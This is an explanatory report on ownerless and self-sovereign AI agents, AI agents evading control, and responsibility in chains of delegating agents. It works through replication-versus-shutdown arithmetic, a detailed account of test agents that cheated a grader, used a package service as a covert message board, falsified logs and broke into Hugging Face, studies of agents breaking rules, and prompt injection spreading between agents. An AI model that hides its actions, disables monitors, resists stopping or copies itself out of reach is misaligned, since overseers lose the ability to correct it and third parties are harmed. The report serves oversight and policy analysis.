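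Hu and colleagues interviewed experts, founders and developers who work on such agents. Many liked the idea of software that no company or government could tamper with. But sealed hardware guarantees only that the program runs unaltered. If the model inside makes bad decisions, or an attacker tricks it, the seal also keeps out anyone trying to repair it. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend flexible fail-safes, and TEE_HEE's seven-day release was an early example of one.

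### Self-sovereign agents

An agent without an owner also needs money. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- *Operational independence*: it performs tasks without people overseeing it in real time.
- *Resource autonomy*: it obtains and spends enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- *Persistence*: it can move or copy itself between providers, so no single party can easily shut it down.
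- *Adaptive capability*: it changes its strategies or tools when conditions change.

In their analysis, the agent keeps the overall goal that its developer gave it and changes only how it pursues that goal. They expect the properties to arrive in stages:

| Level | What the agent can do | How others could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks while a sponsor pays | End the process or revoke its credentials |
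| 2. Self-funded | Earn at least what it costs to run | Shut down its machine, whatever its bank balance |
| 3. Persistent | Start copies of itself on other machines | Remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies and code as well | Remove copies, though it may adapt to each countermeasure |

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue at least equals its operating costs:

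*expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + computing and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts*

Suppose the tide-table agent spends £38 a month on its model, £12 on tide data, £20 on a server, £3 on fees and £7 on failed attempts, or £80 in all. Its readers pay £170 in a good month and £50 in a poor one, and three months in ten are good. Expected monthly revenue is 0.3 × £170 + 0.7 × £50 = £86, which is £6 more than the agent's costs, so it passes.

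The agent could still run out of money. If it starts with £100, four poor months in a row will cost it £120, and the chance that its first four months are all poor is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Because the condition concerns only averages, an agent without a sponsor also needs savings, and Qu and colleagues expect it to keep reserves.

Level 3 becomes practical when new copies start faster than others shut copies down. If each copy starts another every 20 days on average, and hosts shut each one down after 25 days on average, the number of copies grows by 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, or 1%, a day and doubles in about 69 days. Hosts can make the number shrink without catching every copy at once. If they cut the average life of a copy to ten days, the number falls by 5% a day and halves in about two weeks.

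Chance matters when there are few copies. At the first set of rates, a line that starts with one copy dies out 80% of the time (0.04 ÷ 0.05), and a line that starts with ten dies out about 11% of the time, assuming that what happens to one copy doesn't affect the others.

The two conditions can also conflict. An agent can multiply only if there is enough work to support each new agent. A second tide-table agent would share the first one's readers, so each would take in about £43 a month and spend £80.

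### Whether agents can earn their keep

Qu and colleagues admit that the evidence on earnings has a large gap. Benchmarks suggest that agents can earn more than they cost on a range of tasks, but most of these tests cover a single task in isolation. A self-funded agent would have to keep finding work and collecting payment as prices and rules changed, and platforms may ban it for not being human.

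Their real-world example is one user's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model whose maker says it costs roughly a dollar an hour to run. Running an agent all week at that price would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else, including the server. That might be enough, but one good week is poor evidence that an agent could keep covering its costs.

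Truth Terminal did much better financially with little work. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and fans launched a token. According to Hu and colleagues, the market value of all such agents reached $10 billion by December 2024, but that figure reflects what speculators would pay for tokens. Qu and colleagues say most of these agents rely on issuing coins for income, so a change in one platform's rules could end it.

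An agent that steals its computing power doesn't need to earn money. The UK's AI Security Institute had found earlier models good at obtaining computing power but weak at copying themselves onto it and keeping access. By October 2026, experiments at Anthropic suggested that small models may be only months from copying themselves across cheap household devices (Zhou and Freeman, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). The copies would have no central point to shut off, though their number might take days to double.

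If it took five days, people would have to clean each infected device within about a week, on average, to stop the growth. People cleaned up Conficker far more slowly than that.

### Ball's case for tolerating lawful agents

Ball believes that truly self-sovereign agents are coming whatever governments do. A capable agent with a long-term goal has reason to protect its money, computing power and copies, since losing them would stop it reaching the goal. Customers also want many of the abilities that would let an agent sustain itself. Some agents may escape from a developer's tests or a customer's systems, and people will release others deliberately. Better alignment would help, but nobody can impose it on every AI company in the world. Ball doesn't think a ban on open weights would prevent self-sovereign agents either, and suggests that people may need more open models to defend themselves.

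He doesn't welcome any of it, but he would not outlaw all ownerless agents, because he thinks some could be useful and only some will be rogue. He expects agents to compete for online gig work until it pays just enough to keep them running, and many to turn to crime, where margins can be higher. A ban would shut even the harmless ones out of legal work and push them towards crime. He compares it to the war on drugs, which he thinks made the drug trade's problems worse.

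He instead wants every agent to carry a permanent, unique identifier, like an American's Social Security number. In many transactions, the identifier would have to lead to a human user who could answer for negligence or misuse. An agent with no such user would carry an identifier marking it as unattached, and it could trade as long as it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, legitimate businesses would refuse to deal with it and its assets would be frozen.

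People would keep the right to speak anonymously, but they could not rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic genetic material without identifying themselves. Agents without an owner would face extra limits on buying property and operating machinery, because Ball doesn't want one to buy up the houses on his block and bulldoze them.

Under this scheme, the tide-table agent could register as unattached and go on publishing. Blycha and colleagues propose a stricter register that ties every agent to at least one identified legal person, which would exclude the tide-table agent. Their register would give victims somebody to sue. But an agent that already has no owner would remain outside the system, where Ball fears it would turn to crime.

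### Objections to Ball's scheme

One reader of Ball's essay called it outrageous that people at AI companies keep describing the outcome as inevitable. Ball's reasons make it likely that self-sovereign agents will exist somewhere, but they don't establish how many, and he says there could be few or a vast number. Qu and colleagues make the more careful claim that centralised control affects how common such agents are, not whether they exist. That concession matters a lot for policy, because if strict checks by cloud companies kept the number to a few dozen, driving those few into crime might do less harm than admitting millions.

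The argument about crime is also hard to reconcile with Ball's own forecast. If legal work pays only enough to survive and crime pays more, an agent that pursues money has a reason to commit crimes even when legal work is available. Deterrence then depends mostly on the blacklist, which is effective only if criminals are likely to be caught.

It is also unclear whom to blacklist. Ball considers tying identifiers to a whole model family, so that crimes by some agents would exclude every unattached agent running on that model. He concedes that the threshold would have to be much higher than one crime, but argues that this approach would give AI systems doing AI research an incentive to align their successors well.

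If 10,000 unattached agents ran on one open model and 50 of them committed fraud, the blacklist would also cut off the 9,950 agents that did nothing wrong and had no way to restrain the 50. The original model might not even be at fault, since Hu and colleagues cite research in which a few hours of extra training removed an open model's safeguards.

Giving each running agent its own identifier would avoid this unfairness, but a blacklisted agent could start a fresh copy of itself and register it as new. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil and Al Kafi (2026) propose combining a fingerprint of the model with a record of the agent's behaviour, a cryptographic identity and a link to an accountable human. The model fingerprint could help connect the copy to the original, but innocent agents on the same model would share it, and an unattached agent has no human to link to.

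Even perfect identification wouldn't compensate a victim. If an unattached agent defrauds someone of £40,000 and has £600 in its wallet, freezing the wallet recovers 1.5% of the loss. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) draws on maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owners are out of reach. The paper suggests that courts could similarly seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. This may work less well than seizing a ship, because an agent may have little money and copies of it may keep running elsewhere.

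Qu and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring agents to carry insurance or post a bond. They also warn that full legal personhood could shield the people behind an agent, so anyone who materially enables or benefits from it should stay liable. A £40,000 bond would have covered this victim. The tide-table agent, with £6 a month to spare, would need more than 550 years to save for such a bond, so requiring one would shut out many of the harmless agents that Ball wants to tolerate.

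Any register must also distinguish real owners from invented ones. In the last stage of Hu and Fangting's fiction, an agent fabricates its own human owner, whose paperwork is perfect but whom nobody can arrange to meet. The test suggested earlier for unwatched agents, phoning the registered owner and asking for a ten-minute pause, would be useful here too, especially if the caller insists on meeting the owner in person.

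### Whether software can lack an owner in law

A US appeals court has ruled that some software can't be owned, though the software was not an AI agent. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a mixer that pools cryptocurrency from many people so that outsiders can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. It runs on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022, and six users sued. The trial court sided with the Treasury and treated Tornado Cash as an "entity".

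The appeal, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Fifth Circuit, 2024), depended on whether these contracts were property, which sanctions law lets the government block. The judges held that they weren't, because nobody could own them. According to the passage of the opinion that Molly White reproduces, more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a ceremony that permanently removed anyone's power to change or delete the code. After that, nobody could keep anyone else from using it, and the sanctions didn't stop the North Koreans they were aimed at.

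The Treasury also relied on its own definition of property. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the judges found that people could own every example in that definition, from mortgages to merchandise.

The ruling is narrow. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) notes that Tornado Cash also had contracts that could be changed, but the users sued only over those that couldn't. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that the reasoning seems not to apply where an organisation keeps some control of its network. According to Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*, a built-in way to upgrade the code may be enough to bring it within the sanctions power.

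Few AI agents would meet the court's test. TEE_HEE's makers could unplug it, and the company that rents out the tide-table agent's server can switch that agent off. A person can also own an agent's money, even if nobody knows who is entitled to it. A Level 4 agent spread over many hosts would come closer to meeting the test, but each copy would still run on a machine that belonged to somebody. The case concerned only what the government may block, so the court didn't decide who must pay when such software causes harm.

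People can still face punishment for their part in software that no one can own. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, but that August a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of its developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on two other charges.

Another developer, Lewellen, wants to publish cryptocurrency software called Pharos and is challenging in court the Justice Department's reading of the law against unlicensed money transmitting. His appeal brief appears in Coin Center's *Lewellen Opening Brief Filed* (2026). The outcome matters to anyone who plans to release an agent and give up control of it, because prosecutors might use the same law against the maker of an agent that moves other people's money.

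## Agents that evade control

An agent that evades its owner's control can still have an owner. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, during a test that OpenAI researchers had started.

### Recognising evasion by conduct

Investigators often can't tell why an agent did something, but they can usually find out what it did. Four kinds of conduct count as evasion, and each has an innocent look-alike:

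| Conduct | At the joinery | Innocent look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing its actions | The agent edits its log so that a refused order looks approved | A full disk cuts the log short |
| Disabling a monitor | It switches off the script that sends the bookkeeper each day's orders | A software update breaks the script |
| Resisting a stop | It sets a new timer after the bookkeeper deletes the old one | It finishes a batch that was already under way |
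| Leaving its assigned environment | It works through a supplier's computer to get round a block on the firm's server | It opens a website that the firm forgot to block |

One way to distinguish evasion from other behavior is to ask whether the action would serve any purpose if the control didn't exist. For example, an agent would gain nothing by falsifying a log that nobody reads.

### Evading to finish a task or to survive

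The joinery's agent might set itself a new timer because the hinges are still running low or because it is trying to stay in operation, and the log would look the same in either case. If the bookkeeper cancels the hinge order, an agent that only wanted to complete it no longer has a reason to resist being shut down, but an agent trying to stay in operation still does.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) cites a benchmark in which giving agents an option to abort cut cheating from 54% to 9%. In the shutdown experiments described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly stopped resisting once its instructions gave shutdown priority over the task.

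The two purposes can overlap, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses "power-seeking" for an agent that gathers resources, preserves itself and resists interference because doing so helps with almost any goal.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden code, or "flag". To see what the models could do at their best, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they could fetch software packages through a shared internal service.

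Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI invited the AI evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the package service as a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

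*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents took only four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task. OpenAI's grader would have accepted the flags the cheat produced, but the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they got each flag. They spent days trying to find out how to fool the grader, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues.

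The agents got in by using login details that other people had left exposed online and by exploiting previously unknown flaws. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that they also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told the magazine that the agent made every destructive request to cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result.

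| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the package service and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
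| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company didn't know which model the system used or who ran it. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before publishing the disclosure. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model instead.

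OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. The name of OpenAI's package server had also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Identifying the agents' owner took nine days from their first command on a Hugging Face server.

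Several separate events stopped the agents. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but doesn't know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI stopped the active tests after the alert of 19 July and reported the model family shut down by 23 July. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

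### How much control OpenAI had

| Component | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that exposed them | Poor |
| Interruptibility | OpenAI could end the tests quickly, but needed ten days to find and shut down every version of the model | Good for the tests, incomplete for the models |
| Steerability | Agents ignored an explicit instruction to use only the specified weakness, and took orders from each other | Poor |
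| Attributability | Neither company could name the agents' owner for nine days | Poor |

Ball distinguishes between rogue and sovereign agents. These agents' conduct was rogue, but they were not sovereign because OpenAI kept its main means of control throughout. However, OpenAI didn't use those means in time. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network, but they let the test continue. The rebuild in July closed one route, but agents found another within 47 hours of the new service coming online.

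OpenAI reports that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this behaviour after studying the incident, so they may do less well on a new kind of incident.

The agents could steer one another more easily than OpenAI could steer them. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face because its task didn't cover that company. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and one decided not to email a dataset's owner through a hijacked account until it had asked the others, who told it not to send the email.

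### What the agents were trying to do

The agents left their assigned environment, and some tried to conceal what they had done. At least 20% of those METR studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% had records with some false entries. The false entries METR found were small tests. In the cases it saw, the agents said they aimed to fool the automated grader and didn't mention deceiving people.

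Some agents acted against their own survival. To learn how the grader worked, they ran experiments that could crash their programs or end their runs, in which case only the other agents would benefit. One agent with a large budget left agreed to end its run early after others pressed it to "sacrifice". An agent whose main aim was to stay running would be unlikely to agree to that.

But the agents also went well beyond their own tasks. OpenAI found that some had stopped considering what would help them individually and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles power-seeking, even though the aim was to cheat on a test.

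METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that these copies may have described the agents too charitably, and it can't rule out that they lied.

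### Agents inside AI companies

A few months earlier, METR had examined this risk in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

METR divided the question into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive serious efforts to find and remove it. It expected that to change substantially within months.

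The July incident fits this forecast only loosely. OpenAI's researchers had launched the agents themselves, so they had authorized the runs, though not the message board or the attack. The agents kept their operation going for days, but mainly because nobody at OpenAI knew about it, so the incident provides little evidence of how well they could have withstood a determined effort to remove them.

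The four companies gave METR access to their best internal models and to confidential information about monitoring. In return, each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved what METR could publish about it, and could remove or anonymise its confidential information. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. A company with worse results would have had more reason to withdraw, so the report may not represent the industry as a whole.

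Public incident reports have a similar bias. Bouke searched for reports published between January 2025 and September 2026 and found 22 with a primary source, such as a developer's own account. In 13 of them, the agent continued when it could have stopped. These figures can't show how common evasion is, because they leave out incidents that went unnoticed or unpublished and runs in which nothing went wrong.

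### The Missing Boundary experiment

An experiment can also count the runs in which nothing goes wrong. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary office and technical jobs in a simulated workplace, across 1,800 runs. Nobody tried to trick the agents, and they could always do the job without breaking a rule. The researchers counted a loss of control only when an agent took an unauthorised action that had a real effect within the simulation, not when it merely planned one.

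In the main part of the experiment, they ran six jobs 1,200 times and varied three things:

- *Goal pressure*: the agent's instructions did or didn't stress urgency, such as a looming deadline.
- *Weakened constraints*: a summary replaced the agent's earlier history and left out what it was forbidden to do.
- *Unsafe opportunity*: the software did or didn't let the agent carry out a forbidden action.

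Each figure below combines 300 runs, half of them under pressure:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints intact | 0% | 9.33% |
| Constraints left out | 0% | 55% |

Pressure had a smaller effect. When the constraints were missing and a forbidden action was available, it raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, although one of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

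The two zeros are limited evidence, because loss of control is impossible by definition when the software blocks every forbidden action. Comparing 9.33% with 55% is more useful, because it shows what happens when an agent that could break a rule can no longer see that rule.

Ying and colleagues then tried ten new jobs, with pressure and a forbidden action in every run. The violation rate was 62% without the constraints and 0% with them. In a further test, summaries that kept the constraints caused no violations. These results support Summer Yue's explanation of her inbox accident. They also suggest an easy precaution, which is for software to keep an agent's prohibitions word for word when it shortens the rest.

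Most of these violations aren't evasion, because an agent can't knowingly evade a limit it no longer knows about. The 28 violations behind the 9.33% are more relevant, because the agent could still see the rule. The published totals show that all 28 came from a single job, recovering a research file. That job produced 78 violations, but the agent took a forbidden action with constraints missing in only 50 runs, so at least 28 violations must have happened with the constraints intact.

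In the file-recovery job, the models were forbidden to contact an outside service. When they could see the rule, two of the models never broke it, but the other three did in 28 of 30 runs. The average of 9.33% therefore doesn't show that, in this job, some models almost always broke a rule they could read. This job is also the most like the July incident, in which agents that couldn't get what they needed looked for it outside.

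### Separating the attempt from the opportunity

Bouke argues that a single rate of this kind can't show how much depends on the agent and how much on its surroundings. For each attempt at a task, he splits the chance of escape, *e*, into two parts:

*e = a × b*

An agent's chance of escaping is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that it tries something outside its limits and *b* is the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. Suppose one agent tries in 2% of runs and nothing stops it, while another tries in 40% of runs but a firewall blocks 95% of its attempts. Both escape in 2% of runs, but the second would be far more dangerous on a badly protected network.

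The number of attempts matters too. If *h* is the total chance that an attempt ends the run, whether through success, a safe stop or an escape, and the chances stay constant, then:

*chance of escape within K attempts = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]*

Suppose an agent working on an impossible task has a 2% chance of escaping at each attempt. If it never gives up, *h*, the chance that the run ends at each attempt, is also 2%, and the agent has a 64% chance of escaping within 50 attempts. If it also has an 8% chance at each attempt of stopping to report the problem, *h* is 10%, and the total chance of escape never exceeds 20%, however long it runs.

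The July figures are consistent with this pattern. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. By Bouke's calculation, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. However, the formula describes that incident only roughly, because the agents learned from each other and their chance of escaping rose over time.

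Most tests don't collect enough information for such calculations. Of the 102 evaluations Bouke audited, 87 recorded whether agents broke their limits or cheated, but only 20 of those also treated a safe stop as a separate result. None reported everything his model needs. Ying and colleagues counted agents that stopped safely in the same category as those that finished the job.

### Evidence on power-seeking

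Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an agent seek power. They asked whether each study measured the right thing, covered it fully and would apply outside the laboratory. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability.

Six properties received the same grade, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (getting credit for a task without doing it as intended). The evidence on self-replication was "speculative", because the only two studies disagreed. Situational awareness, an AI system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was "weakly implausible". No study scored highly on whether its results would apply in real use.

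The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it predates the July incident. Its conclusion about situational awareness already looks out of date, since the agents at OpenAI discussed at length how the grader would judge them. The incident also provides evidence of reward hacking that affected a real company, although the hacking began in a test. It provides much less evidence about self-preservation, since some agents sacrificed their own runs.

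### Were these only configuration failures?

A sceptic could say that such incidents show bad security and nothing about agents' goals. OpenAI set impossible tasks, removed its usual safeguards and connected the sandboxes to a service with serious flaws. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Bouke found that the environment had let a forbidden action take effect in 20 of his 22 incidents. In the ten new jobs that Ying and colleagues tried, restoring the constraints ended the violations.

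The figure of 20 out of 22 probably overstates how often the surroundings are at fault, because blocked attempts are less likely to become published incidents. Missing constraints can't explain what happened in July, because the agents' instructions limited them to one weakness in one program.

A flaw in the sandbox explains how an attempt succeeded but not why an agent made it. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server" and not Hugging Face's systems. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack took part in it. OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for getting into places they weren't supposed to reach. Such probing became more common during one training run. This tendency of the model would remain even if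 OpenAI fixed every flaw in the sandbox.

The tendency is narrower than talk of rogue AI suggests. The agents' actions were aimed at passing a test and helping each other, with little sign of aiming at survival or damage. The tendency also depends heavily on circumstances, as the hundredfold drop shows. But when there are many agents, some can still attack even after a drop of that size. If 3% of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number from 600 to six. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

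Bouke warns that the two parts of his formula aren't fully independent, because what an agent tries depends on what its surroundings make possible. An owner can still learn a lot by recording blocked attempts as well as successful ones. If the joinery's firewall stops its agent from reaching a supplier's private files forty times in a week, the firm has lost nothing so far, but it should find out why the agent keeps trying before giving it access to anything else.

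## Tracing responsibility when agents delegate to other agents

During the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents took another agent's "GO" as permission to run code at Hugging Face. Agents also take instructions from each other in ordinary business, since an agent that can delegate to a specialist often gets more done. If something goes wrong, whoever finds the damage has to trace it back through several agents to someone who can answer for it. Each agent has its own permissions and operator, and perhaps a different developer.

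### One order, five handovers

Suppose the joinery is fitting lockers at a swimming pool. The bookkeeper tells the purchasing agent to buy hinges, and it passes the job to a trade-buying service's agent. That agent hires a negotiating agent from another company, which agrees a price and engages a haulier's freight agent. The freight agent starts a booking agent to reserve a van. Each agent writes a new message for the next one, and something drops out each time:

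| Handover | Message | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper to purchasing agent | 400 brass hinges by Friday, returnable, £600 at most with delivery | The reason for brass, which is that steel rusts in damp air |
| Purchasing agent to buying service | 400 brass hinges by Friday, £600 at most | The right to return them, and the fact that £600 includes delivery |
| Buying service to negotiating agent | 400 brass-finish hinges by Friday, £600 at most | The joinery's name, because the service is now the customer |
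| Negotiating agent to freight agent | Collect one pallet and deliver it by Friday | Any limit on the price |
| Freight agent to booking agent | Reserve a van for Thursday night | Any way for the joinery to cancel |

The joinery gets £590 of brass-plated steel hinges that it can't return, and owes another £140 for the van. Apart from the mistaken change from "brass" to "brass-finish", every agent roughly followed the message it received. If the pool postpones the job on Wednesday, the bookkeeper can tell the purchasing agent to stop, and it will, but the other four agents will carry on because they have no information about her.

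Tang and Saadé describe the general problem as agents acting for people whose intent may be indirect, outdated or only partly stated. They want records that let investigators reconstruct both what a system did and how authority passed through it.

### How often the whole record survives

Suppose each handover leaves a usable record of who asked whom for what 95% of the time. The chance that all five records survive is:

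*0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77*

About 23 orders in 100 would therefore have at least one gap. For 95 orders in 100 to have a complete chain, each handover would need to succeed about 99% of the time.

This calculation assumes that a gap at one handover makes a gap at another neither more nor less likely. Real failures often share a cause. For example, all five agents might send their logs to the same storage company. If their failures always coincided, the whole record would survive 95% of the time. If they never coincided, it would survive 75% of the time (1 − 5 × 0.05). So 77% is close to the worst possible figure, and a shared cause would raise it.

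But a shared cause also makes the failures more damaging. When gaps are independent, 90% of the broken chains have only one missing link, and an investigator can often guess it from the links on either side. All five records disappear in only about one in 3.2 million orders, compared with one in 20 when the gaps always coincide. A second log that also works 95% of the time would raise the share of complete chains to almost 99% if it failed independently of the first, but a copy on the same server might add nothing.

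Records can also be missing more often for the orders that cause harm. Suppose ten of 1,000 orders are fraudulent, and the agents handling those ten keep a usable record of each handover only 60% of the time. The average chance of fully tracing an order falls only from 77.4% to 76.7%, but an investigator could expect to trace fewer than one of the ten frauds through all five handovers (0.6⁵ ≈ 8%). A firm should test its records on suspicious orders as well as on a random sample.

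Agents that check each other can also fail together. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents Doug and Mira turned away the supposed "real Andy", and each backed up the other's conclusion. Shapira and colleagues call this an echo chamber because both agents had relied on the same Discord account. Mira's agreement therefore added very little support to Doug's conclusion.

### Many hands, confused deputies and crumple zones

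Assigning responsibility within a large group was difficult long before AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively.

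His approach works less well for the hinge order, because software agents carried out most of the steps. The buying service's agent dropped the returns condition, but blaming it would achieve nothing. The people who contributed were the engineers and managers who had set up each agent months earlier, and none of them knew about this order. However, an agent can record every message it sends, which no government department has ever been able to do.

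Norm Hardy's *confused deputy*, from a 1988 article on computer security, explains how a low-ranking party can use someone else's authority. Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory that also held the system's billing records. Users could ask the compiler to save debugging output to a file of their choice. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it could not determine which of its permissions to use for whom.

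Hardy's solution was to make each request carry its own permission, so that the compiler could write only where the user could. In a chain of agents, the request needs to carry its permission at every handover. But any text can confuse a language model, whereas a file name could confuse Hardy's compiler in only one way. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens and can't reliably tell them apart, so software outside the model has to check the permissions.

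The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The pilots took much of the blame, although they had suddenly been left in control when the autopilot disconnected after its sensors iced up.

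The bookkeeper is an obvious candidate for this role if she clicked "allow" at some point. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, warns that approval fatigue undermines the accountability that approvals are meant to provide. In the log, her click would still look like a decision. Unlike a pilot, she was not operating the system when the mistake happened. The nearest human could just as easily be a van driver who had nothing to do with the order.

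Under the law on human agents, as set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and is then responsible to the original principal for what the subagent does. If the bookkeeper hired a human buyer who hired a negotiator, the joinery could hold the buyer responsible for the negotiator's mistakes.

Software can't fill either role. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and Tang and Saadé warn against confusing the computer scientist's "agent" with the lawyer's. The chain of legal responsibility therefore runs through the operators. The joinery could claim against the buying service, which could claim against the negotiating company, if their contracts allow it. When the purchasing agent starts a second copy of itself on the firm's account, there is no new party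 to claim against, because the firm is using both copies.

### What experiments have found

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Amr Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had models translate text back and forth through chains of languages. Errors built up with each pass, though tighter prompts and less random output reduced them. Delegation is a different task, and an agent that passes on "400 brass hinges" has much less to get wrong, but the test shows why agents should copy limits word for word instead of restating them.

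In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Harold Triedman, Rishi Jha and Vitaly Shmatikov planted hostile text in web pages and files for teams of agents to read. When the agents ran on GPT-4o and the text was on a web page, the teams ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the program coordinating them. The attack could work even when each agent refused harmful requests by itself. One agent would report the planted text as if it were an error message or advice, and the coordinator would then pass it to an agent that could run code. This is a version of Hardy's confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, spread over several programs. Newer models resist planted instructions better than GPT-4o does, but text can still pass from an agent that reads it to an agent that acts on it.

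The security company AppOmni found a similar route in ServiceNow's business software in November 2025. By default, some of the software's agents could find and recruit one another. An ordinary employee could hide an instruction in a record, wait for an administrator's harmless agent to read it, and have that agent recruit a more powerful one. The recruited agent worked with the administrator's permissions, so its actions would appear in the log as the administrator's. ServiceNow said that the software was working as intended and clarified its documentation.

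False reports can also spread through a chain of agents. Shapira and colleagues point out that when an agent misreports its own work, people and other agents may rely on the false record in later decisions. If the freight agent reports that it booked a van when it didn't, the purchasing agent will tell the bookkeeper that the van is booked, without knowing that this is false.

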